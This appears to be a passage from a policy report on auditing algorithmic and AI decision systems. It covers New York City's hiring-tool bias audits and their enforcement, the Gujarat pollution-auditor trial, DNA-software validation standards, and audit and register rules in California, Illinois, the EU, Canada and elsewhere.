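An auditor who has too little real data may use test data, for which DCWP set no requirements. About 16 percent of the reports were based on test data. In some audits, a random number function generated the scores for invented applicants, so the results reflected the function and not the hiring tool. In another, the test data had exactly the same selection rate for every group.

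Impact ratios based on the median score can also be misleading. Suppose software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

### How missing data can reverse a result

Applicants often don't state their race or sex. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool assessed, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. DCWP doesn't let auditors fill the gaps by inferring race or sex with software. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were.

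In the first example audit in the city's rule, the software selected 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The software also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such people could change a result. If x people are missing, they assume that all of them might belong to the group in question:

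Lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + x)

Highest possible selection rate = (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

They then divide by the highest published rate, which here is the white applicants' 51.7 percent.

| Assumption about the 250 people | Black applicants' selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the model audit | 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All Black, all rejected | 170 ÷ 640 = 26.6% | 0.51 |
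| All Black, all selected | 420 ÷ 640 = 65.6% | 1.27 |
| 22 Black, all 22 rejected | 170 ÷ 412 = 41.3% | 0.798 |

The second and third rows are extremes that would hardly ever occur. In the third, white applicants would fall short, with a ratio of 0.79. The last row is more worrying, because if only 22 of the 250 people of unknown race were rejected Black applicants, a pass under the four-fifths rule would become a failure.

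If the applicants whose race is unknown had the same racial mix as the rest, about 38 of them would be Black. The ratio would then fall below 0.8 if the software had selected six or fewer of those 38. That may be unlikely, because the software selected Black applicants who stated their race at a far higher rate, but the published figures don't rule it out.

Under the most pessimistic assumption about people whose group was unknown, 70 percent of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 percent when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these people had the same mix of groups as those whose group was known. So the missing data leave many results in doubt even under a fairly mild assumption, but they don't show that the tools were biased.

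Some companies described these audits in much stronger terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

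### Ten recommendations

Gerchick and colleagues propose ten changes for future audit laws:

1. The enforcing agency should collect all audits on one public website, and employers should post theirs at a standard web address.
2. Employers should keep old audits online. Some had overwritten the 2023 version with the 2024 one.
3. Audits should be in a format that computers can read, and should give the tool's version, the date of first use and the period the data covers.
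4. Auditors should test for bias against more groups, including by age, disability and pregnancy.
5. Auditors should get more access to the system than its inputs and outputs.
6. Auditors should calculate selection rates for people whose group is unknown, and show how far those people could change the results.
7. Auditors should explain how they combined data, and measure gaps at the cut-offs employers really use.
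8. Auditors should reach an overall verdict under published guidelines.
9. Employers should disclose who reviewed the audit and how they decide what to change.
10. Employers should register an audit before using a tool, and the agency should check compliance and impose clear penalties.

The first three are easy to carry out and would have saved the researchers most of the hundreds of hours they spent. The sixth needs only data that the auditor already has. But the list does not solve null compliance, because an employer that believes its tool falls outside the law would not register an audit either. The researchers acknowledge that a suitably broad definition is also important, but treat it as outside their paper's scope.

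### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits state and local agencies, published its findings on DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm DLA Piper.

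DCWP found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The violations are unproven, and one company could account for several, but the difference suggests that DCWP had not looked closely. DCWP had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for advice, but DLA Piper reports that the agency used neither.

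The 32 companies came from lists by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU, so all of them had published something. Neither review could have identified an employer that used a covered tool but published nothing.

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received only two in the period. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 percent of them never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. Fixing the phone line would solve only part of the problem, because DCWP asks people to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation, which applicants can't do if the employer never disclosed the tool.

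DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. But receiving only two complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, because most test complaints were misrouted and applicants often can't know that anything is wrong.

DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to publish clearer instructions, train staff, track complaints from start to finish, seek technical advice, check that audits are renewed each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

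DCWP's enforcement powers are not entirely clear. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. The law's text does not require a complaint before the city acts, and it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation. But it grants no specific power to demand an employer's records.

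### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP at the start of 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from another law firm, WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the agency's budget and staff, and that a new Research and Analytics Division has made it better able to run investigations that depend on data. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), The Chief's report on an October City Council hearing, says Levine's strategy for regulating AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

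Other issues have been more visible in the agency's work than bias audits. Levine's early priorities were pricing practices, subscriptions, algorithmic decision-making and worker protection. In February, DCWP (2026) announced inspections of employment agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 businesses in a campaign called "Fee Free February". Local Law 144 also applies to employment agencies, and Wright and colleagues had found no audits from any of them, so DCWP already has a list of businesses it could check for missing audits.

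The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees. The law ordering the study, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, takes its definition of a hiring tool from Local Law 144, so the study could miss the same tools that employers have left out of the audits.

### What the law achieved

Before 2023, an outsider could rarely learn how often an employer's software selected people of each race and sex. Even the federal employment discrimination agency usually needed a complaint to see such figures. Under the law, employers posted 116 audits online, which Gerchick and colleagues combined in a public dataset. Researchers could show how weak the audits were only because employers had to publish them. Over half of the audits also contained a result that the employer would probably have preferred to keep private.

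The law also created a market for a new service, bias auditing. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, and people drafting later laws can learn from those auditors' experience, including their mistakes.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law also led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the software, but no law makes employers publish human recruiters' selection rates. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

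### The text, the enforcement and the fear of lawsuits

Perfect enforcement would have fixed only some of these problems. If DCWP had checked every employer from the first day, it would have found missing dates, expired audits and impossible ratios. But it would have had no grounds to object to an employer that gave a biased score a third of the weight, pooled its results with a larger company's, or kept using a tool after a terrible audit result. The law's text allows these last three failures, which are probably the most serious.

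DCWP wrote much of that text itself. The Council used the phrase "substantially assist" without defining it, and said that an audit should "include but not be limited to" a test for unequal impact on the listed groups. The agency chose the narrow definition, the median, and the loose conditions for pooled and test data. It could probably tighten all of these by amending its rule. Adding a pass mark or a duty on software developers would be a larger change, and would more likely require the Council to act.

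The misdirected calls, the superficial reviews and the lack of follow-up were failures of enforcement, but some were also partly caused by the law itself. It did not require a register of hiring tools, so the agency had no simple way to notice a missing audit.

Fear of lawsuits is the hardest cause to measure, because null compliance hides the employers it affects. Still, the incentive not to publish is clear. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case could cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring such a case, and no federal rule protects an employer that publishes one because a city requires it. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against disparate-impact liability may lower that risk but doesn't remove it.

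The narrow definition also lets a nervous employer lawfully avoid the audit requirement by giving the score too little weight for the law to apply. The employer can then keep using the software without publishing its figures.

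## Who should audit, and who checks the auditors?

New York City's hiring law requires an independent auditor but lets the employer choose and pay that auditor. An auditor who reports embarrassing results may lose next year's contract to one who doesn't. The same conflict of interest exists wherever companies buy their own audits, including in accounting and credit rating.

Defenders of the arrangement usually argue that auditors have reputations to protect. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, takes the big accounting firms as its model because they risk their reputations on every set of accounts they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The threat of collapse deters auditors only if someone is likely to discover a false audit.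 A reputation for leniency may even attract companies looking for an auditor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

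Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm had to give up a client after three years, and it could lose its certification for a false report.

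Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent about 24,000 rupees on average. That was still less than it would have cost to take all the measurements at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

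1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20 percent.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

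A 20 percent chance that the agency will repeat any given reading is enough to make regular cheating risky. If the agency picks readings independently and an auditor invents five, the chance that the agency will repeat at least one of the invented readings is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). If the auditor invents fifteen, the chance is 96 percent.

The agency also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could measure how much auditors there misreported. Those auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, probably because very low readings might have attracted attention. At the plants in the trial, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful at the trial plants, so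 the change doesn't seem to have come from selecting more honest people.

Pollution at the trial plants also fell. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The reduction was largest at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved these for readings far above the limit.

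### Would the same changes work for software?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same result. The researchers have some weaker evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

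Some algorithmic audits, like pollution readings, produce a number that a second auditor can check. With the same records, the second auditor could recalculate an impact ratio for less than it costs to send a technician back to a factory. But if the company selected those records, both auditors can be wrong in the same way. The agency in Gujarat took its own samples at the plant, and the software equivalent would be to let the second auditor draw records directly from the deployer's database.

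Some audit questions can't be checked by repeating a measurement. For example, two competent auditors could disagree about whether a hospital should use future costs to predict medical need. Paying them according to how closely they agree could make them avoid unusual but correct criticisms. A second opinion is useful for such questions, but the auditor's pay shouldn't depend on agreeing with it.

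Random assignment also requires enough auditors who understand the systems they might be assigned. Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 auditors in New York's published hiring audits, and someone who can test a hiring tool may know little about child welfare. Truthful reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on them, but an employer in New York can publish a very poor impact ratio without breaking the hiring law. A more honest auditor would therefore give that employer less reason to change than the plants had.

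The trial is still strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them and whether anyone checks their work. It also shows that formal rules achieve little without such checks, since the old system already had qualification requirements, limits on repeat work and severe penalties.

### An audit can meet a weak standard

Auditors in Gujarat knew which readings broke the law, but when a standard is vague, even an honest auditor can approve a poor system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study by Jin, Asemota and colleagues (April 2026), shows how this can happen in American crime laboratories.

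Probabilistic genotyping software helps analysts interpret DNA from a crime scene, particularly when a sample contains DNA from several people. The analyst enters the sample, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed with its probability if someone else did. The makers of one such program, STRmix, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

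A laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases, partly to establish which kinds of sample it can handle reliably. In 2020 a standards body set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for these tests, ASB 018. Judges use such standards when deciding whether a jury may see the software's results. In one federal case, the court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results.

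Jin and colleagues found five test reports in the only central public collection they knew of, although they estimate that about a hundred exist. All five could count as compliant with the standard's individual requirements when they read ambiguous wording as permissively as possible. The standard doesn't state its goals explicitly, so they inferred them from its wording and an accompanying factsheet, and found large gaps between those goals and the reports.

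| What the standard aims for | What the reports contained |
|---|---|
| Tests of the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst would have to estimate |
| Performance requirements set in advance | Results that the laboratories simply called "high" or "as expected" |
| Enough samples for a reliable result | One laboratory tested consistency between repeated runs on a single four-person sample |
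| Limits on which samples analysts may use the software for | None of the five set such limits on the basis of the errors they found |

The first gap could easily hide serious mistakes. In a New York City test that did use analysts' estimates, the analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of these errors caused the software to miss people whose DNA was present. The Maryland State Police laboratory reported that up to 16 percent of its results wrongly pointed away from a true contributor, yet it concluded that the software had performed as expected without ever having specified what error rate would be too high.

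The missing limits also matter for due process. Federal courts have excluded results when a sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested, but a defendant can't make that argument if the laboratory never set a range.

The standard allowed all this because it required laboratories only to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, not to measure that effect. It also did not specify who must do the testing. A memo in the Colorado report suggests that the software's developer had done at least some of it.

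The laboratories were testing software they wanted to use, so these reports lacked independence too. But an outside auditor following the same standard could have produced the same reports. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it, so the study is better evidence of what the standard permits than of what it caused. All five concern STRmix. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software. Official assessors might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did.

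### When suppliers describe their own products

Many public agencies ask the supplier about a system instead of commissioning an audit. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, has a standard form for this, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 suppliers and public employees.

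Suppliers were best at describing what their products were for. Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those named or described a measure. Others gave figures that no reader could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". 22 forms provided little or no relevant information about training data. One supplier wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods".

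The interviews help explain why. Suppliers saw the public forms as a chance to advertise, and worried that competitors would read anything technical. Some also couldn't answer, because they had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it.

Making the forms public seems to have made suppliers less candid, which is awkward for supporters of public audits. One way around this is to give the confidential details to an auditor or the purchasing agency and publish the findings. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies treat the forms as the start of a conversation and rely on independent audits or trials to judge quality. Although they worked closely with the coalition, they advised it against certifying products based on the forms alone.

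Audit washing means using a weak audit to make a system look sound. If a prosecutor tells a judge that software met ASB 018, and the judge takes this as evidence that it is reliable for a type of sample nobody tested, the audit has made the software seem more reliable than testing has shown. A completed FactSheet would have the same effect if an agency presented it as proof that the agency had examined a product, although a FactSheet isn't an audit. This can happen even if nobody lies, the laboratory follows every instruction, and the supplier answers every question.

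### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California adopted two laws about the people who audit AI. Neither requires anyone to have an audit.

The first, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of the signed text, the agency must publish the criteria for recognition by January 2028. The criteria must consider technical skill, conflicts of interest and freedom from the audited company's control. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation, for example for misrepresenting facts in an audit report.

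A verification organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and report relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to include audit results. The law also states that no company has to hire a verification organisation to develop or use AI in California.

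The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a March 2025 version of the bill that offered developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. Immunity would have given developers a powerful reason to get certified, but it would have been dangerous if the certifier was lenient, because people harmed by the system would have lost their claim. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. A California Assembly analysis describes another earlier version, in which a state commission would have written a minimum standard and an advanced one. The final law only directs the agency to seek advice on standards from working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety but need not include people affected by automated decisions.

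The second law, AB 1405, concerns registration. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The term covers audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The signed text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), places several duties on registered auditors:

- They may not audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would compromise their independence, though a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as one.
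- They may not audit their own work, such as a system they helped to design.
- They may not assign staff who, in the past 12 months, worked for the audited company on the matters under audit.
- Staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.
- They must give the company a signed report that lists its faults, possible remedies, and any important evidence or access the auditor lacked.
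- They must keep the report and its supporting evidence for ten years.

Licensed accountants can satisfy some of these duties by following their profession's own rules.

The duty to disclose missing evidence makes it harder for a company to withhold records and then advertise a clean result. The rules against auditing one's own work also address an obvious conflict of interest. But registration doesn't test auditors' competence. Auditors describe their qualifications and methods, and the agency publishes what they submit with a notice that the state doesn't endorse them. They must follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and the genotyping study shows how little a recognised standard can require.

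The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The law doesn't require the agency to recheck a sample of audits, or require anyone to publish the audit report, which goes to the audited company. A rejected job applicant can hardly report a bad audit without seeing it, so most useful complaints will probably have to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

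American financial auditors face closer supervision. As Duflo and colleagues note, Congress created a separate body in 2002 that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Under AB 1405, California's agency has weaker versions of the first two powers and cannot itself impose fines.

### Compulsory yearly audits in Illinois and Europe

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires a very small group of companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it applies to developers of the most powerful AI models with annual revenue above $500 million. The audits cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, but not hiring tools or benefits formulas.

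The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

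The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which requires the developer to follow a safety plan that it writes itself. The act lists subjects the plan must cover, but the developer chooses the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A company with a careless plan could therefore do well in the audit if it followed that plan. A public report would at least let outsiders criticise the plan as well as the company's compliance.

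Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company again pays for the audit. An auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous year, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. Unlike New York's hiring law, article 37 requires the auditor to give an overall opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

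| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Rarely anyone | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | A random draw | A central fund | An independent agency, by random visits | The plant and the regulator |
| California | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | A state agency, after a complaint | The company |
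| Illinois | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely | Everyone, with redactions |
| EU, article 37 | The platform | The platform | The European Commission, if it investigates | Everyone, with redactions |

None of the three current laws has adopted the central features of the Gujarat trial. But Illinois's law already lets a state agency charge large developers a shared fee for administering the act, and legislators could extend that fee to create a central fund that pays auditors chosen by the agency.

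### Government audit offices

A government audit office avoids much of this conflict because the agencies it examines don't choose or pay it. Many such offices also have a legal right to see records, which journalists and academics usually lack.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and performance, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 against a framework it had published the year before. Only three met all the basic requirements. The problems with the other six included weak control over how the algorithm performed, possible bias, and poor protection against unauthorised access. One of the six was the national police's system for predicting where crime would occur. The court chose both the systems and the standard, and it published the results for each system by name.

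The New York State Comptroller's office has audited New York City's own use of AI, in a 2023 report and again in August 2026. For the 2023 report, the office looked at four city agencies, including the police, and concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. In 2025, the office reviewed companies' hiring audits and found possible violations that the city's enforcement agency had missed. That review was much like a back-check in Gujarat, except that it came long after the audits and had no effect on what the auditors earned.

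Audit offices also have weaknesses. They usually can't order an agency to change anything, and New York's enforcement agency declined some of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their powers often cover only government bodies, so they may be unable to inspect a supplier's code. They also tend to focus on whether public money was well spent, and in Michigan, the Auditor General's concern about uncollected fraud penalties helped bring about the software that falsely accused tens of thousands of people.

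Skilled staff are expensive, too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records an official estimate that an earlier version of the state's auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, even though a register involves no auditing. An office with a similar budget could examine only some of a large government's systems each year. Gujarat's pollution regulator, which oversees about 20,000 plants, had the same kind of problem. The High Court turned to private auditors after the state's own inspections had proved disappointing.

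Public and private auditors can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Private firms could do most of the routine testing, while a public office assigned the work and repeated a random sample of the tests. The office would need enough experts to recognise a bad audit, but far fewer than it would need to audit every system itself.

### Protecting outside researchers

Journalists and academics can also check both the system and its official auditor, although companies can often block their work even without being their clients. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw for the study. Facebook cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. Sam Levine, then a senior official at the commission, replied that the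 order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

American researchers have only partial legal protection. The federal ruling that testing a website for discrimination does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't stop a company from closing their accounts or suing them for breach of contract. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under that act for good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find.

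A law could turn that promise into a right, though it would need conditions. A claim to be doing research can't be enough, because in the 2010s an academic's quiz app collected the Facebook data that ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Legislators could require researchers to collect only the personal data the test needs, store it securely and publish their methods.

California's new register shouldn't affect most of this work, because the register covers audits of a company's internal controls, while outsiders usually test what a system does. But a university team might have to register if a company invited it in to check compliance with state law. Legal protection does little for research on benefits or sentencing systems, because outsiders can't test them through an ordinary account and need access to the government's records.

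## What do laws now require outside New York City?

Outside New York City, most laws on automated decision systems either let the organisation that builds or uses a system examine it, or require no examination. The table compares four of these laws. As of December 2026, only Canada's is in full effect.

| | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | Colorado's SB 26-189 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
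| Start | 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses | Compulsory since April 2020 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| What triggers it | Using AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring | A federal system that makes or assists an administrative decision | Software that affects a decision about work, housing, credit, benefits or similar matters | An employer relying mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone |
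| Who examines the system | Usually its developer | The department, plus a reviewer if the risk score is high enough | Nobody | Nobody, but a person checks each decision |
| Standard | General requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy | Safeguards that depend on the risk score | None for the system | Other evidence must support the software's output |
| What is public | A database entry | The questionnaire results and a summary of the review | A notice that the software is in use | Nothing |
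| After a bad result | The developer must fix or withdraw the system, and may face a fine | Measures within government | No penalty for poor performance as such | The employer may not use the output |
| What the person can do | Ask for an explanation, or complain to a regulator | Get an explanation and use existing appeals | Correct data and ask for human review | Ask for a description of the data, or complain to the state |

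### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI much as other European laws regulate lifts or toys, and it places its main duties on the developer. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which an annex lists by purpose. These include software that screens job applicants, marks exams, scores credit, helps judges or decides who gets public benefits.

The act probably doesn't cover some of the systems described in earlier sections. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which probably excludes the income averaging in Michigan and Australia. The annex covers some software that assesses whether a person will commit a crime, but it doesn't seem to cover software that forecasts where crime will happen, like PredPol's.

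Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment. For nearly all the uses in the annex, the developer does the assessment itself. It confirms that its quality management meets the act's requirements, compares the system's technical documents with those requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system match the documents. It then signs a declaration that the system complies. Only some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor.

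The act sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. The developer states the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and initially decides whether that level is appropriate.

Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. The assessment describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer reports the results to a national regulator.

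The public will see less information than this. Developers must register each high-risk system in an EU database and include a description of its purpose and a copy of the declaration. Public authorities add a summary of their impact assessment. Entries for policing and migration go into a section that only officials can read.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and of the main elements of that decision. It adds to the data protection rights described earlier and applies even if a human made the final decision. It doesn't entitle people to test the system or to have the decision changed.

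None of this amounts to a public audit, because the developer examines its own product against loose requirements and publishes its conclusion without most of the evidence. Regulators can demand documents, training data and sometimes source code, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A regulator could use these powers to carry out a thorough audit, but the act doesn't require regular audits or oblige the regulator to publish what it finds.

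Companies were due to start meeting the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the National Law Review, the new date for uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement is 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use until those duties apply. Systems already on the market by the deadline are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

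The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. This could help auditors in Europe avoid the missing data that left so many New York results in doubt.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to a public audit, but it binds only federal departments. It covers systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, including simple rule-based ones, so it would apply to a formula like the one used in Robodebt.

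Before launching a system, the department answers more than 100 questions about its risks and safeguards. The tool adds up the risk points and expresses them as a percentage of the maximum. If the answers about safeguards earn at least 80 percent of the available points, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. The final score places the system at one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 percent.

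Suppose a benefits system has a risk score of 58 percent, which is level III. With good enough safeguards, the score becomes:

58 × 0.85 = 49.3 percent

That moves the system to level II, where the software may decide alone, whereas a person must make the final decision at level III. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a team that wants full automation has a reason to answer optimistically. But the department must publish the results on a government website, where outsiders can dispute them.

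From level II upwards, the department must also have at least one expert review the system, and publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The department chooses the expert, who may work for another part of government. The department must test its data for bias, monitor results, explain refusals and tell people how to appeal. When it buys a company's software, it must keep the right to let outsiders audit that software. The directive sets no minimum standard for accuracy or fairness, and departments that ignore the directive face internal management measures rather than fines.

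Compliance seems to have been poor. In 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools that the federal government had used or tried. By then, departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the directive doesn't cover older tools or those that play no part in decisions about people. But outsiders had to compile the register themselves, and they couldn't easily tell which of the missing assessments the directive required.

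### How complete are public registers?

A public register could make it easier to tell where an audit is missing, and the difficulty of doing so was the main obstacle to enforcement in New York. In November 2025, Canada's government published a register of more than 400 AI systems. Other governments' registers have been far from complete.

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal, but didn't make it compulsory. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems. Only about 5 percent were in the register, though some of the others were experiments or posed little risk.

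The United Kingdom has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for describing a tool's purpose, data and risks and the role of staff. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than law. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the government had published only 33 records by that January. A private member's bill, the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, proposed to put transparency standards into law and require public authorities to complete impact assessments.

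California law requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or plan to use. The definition, quoted in a California Assembly analysis of SB 947, includes systems that only assist decisions about housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. CalMatters reported in 2025 that the department had surveyed nearly 200 state bodies and found no such systems, although the state's prisons scored inmates on their risk of reoffending.

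These governments all relied on agencies to report their own systems. An official could check the reports against purchasing records, but this would miss tools that an agency's own staff built. Even a complete register wouldn't be an audit, because an entry can describe a system accurately without giving its error rates.

### Australia's proposed law

Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, three years after the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one.

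OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page from a parliamentary tracker, summarises the bill of the same name. Agencies would have to assess risks before automating a significant decision, tell the people it affects, and give them a meaningful explanation. For high-risk uses, a human would have to be able to override the software. The bill would generally ban automating decisions that call for discretion. It would also create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit systems.

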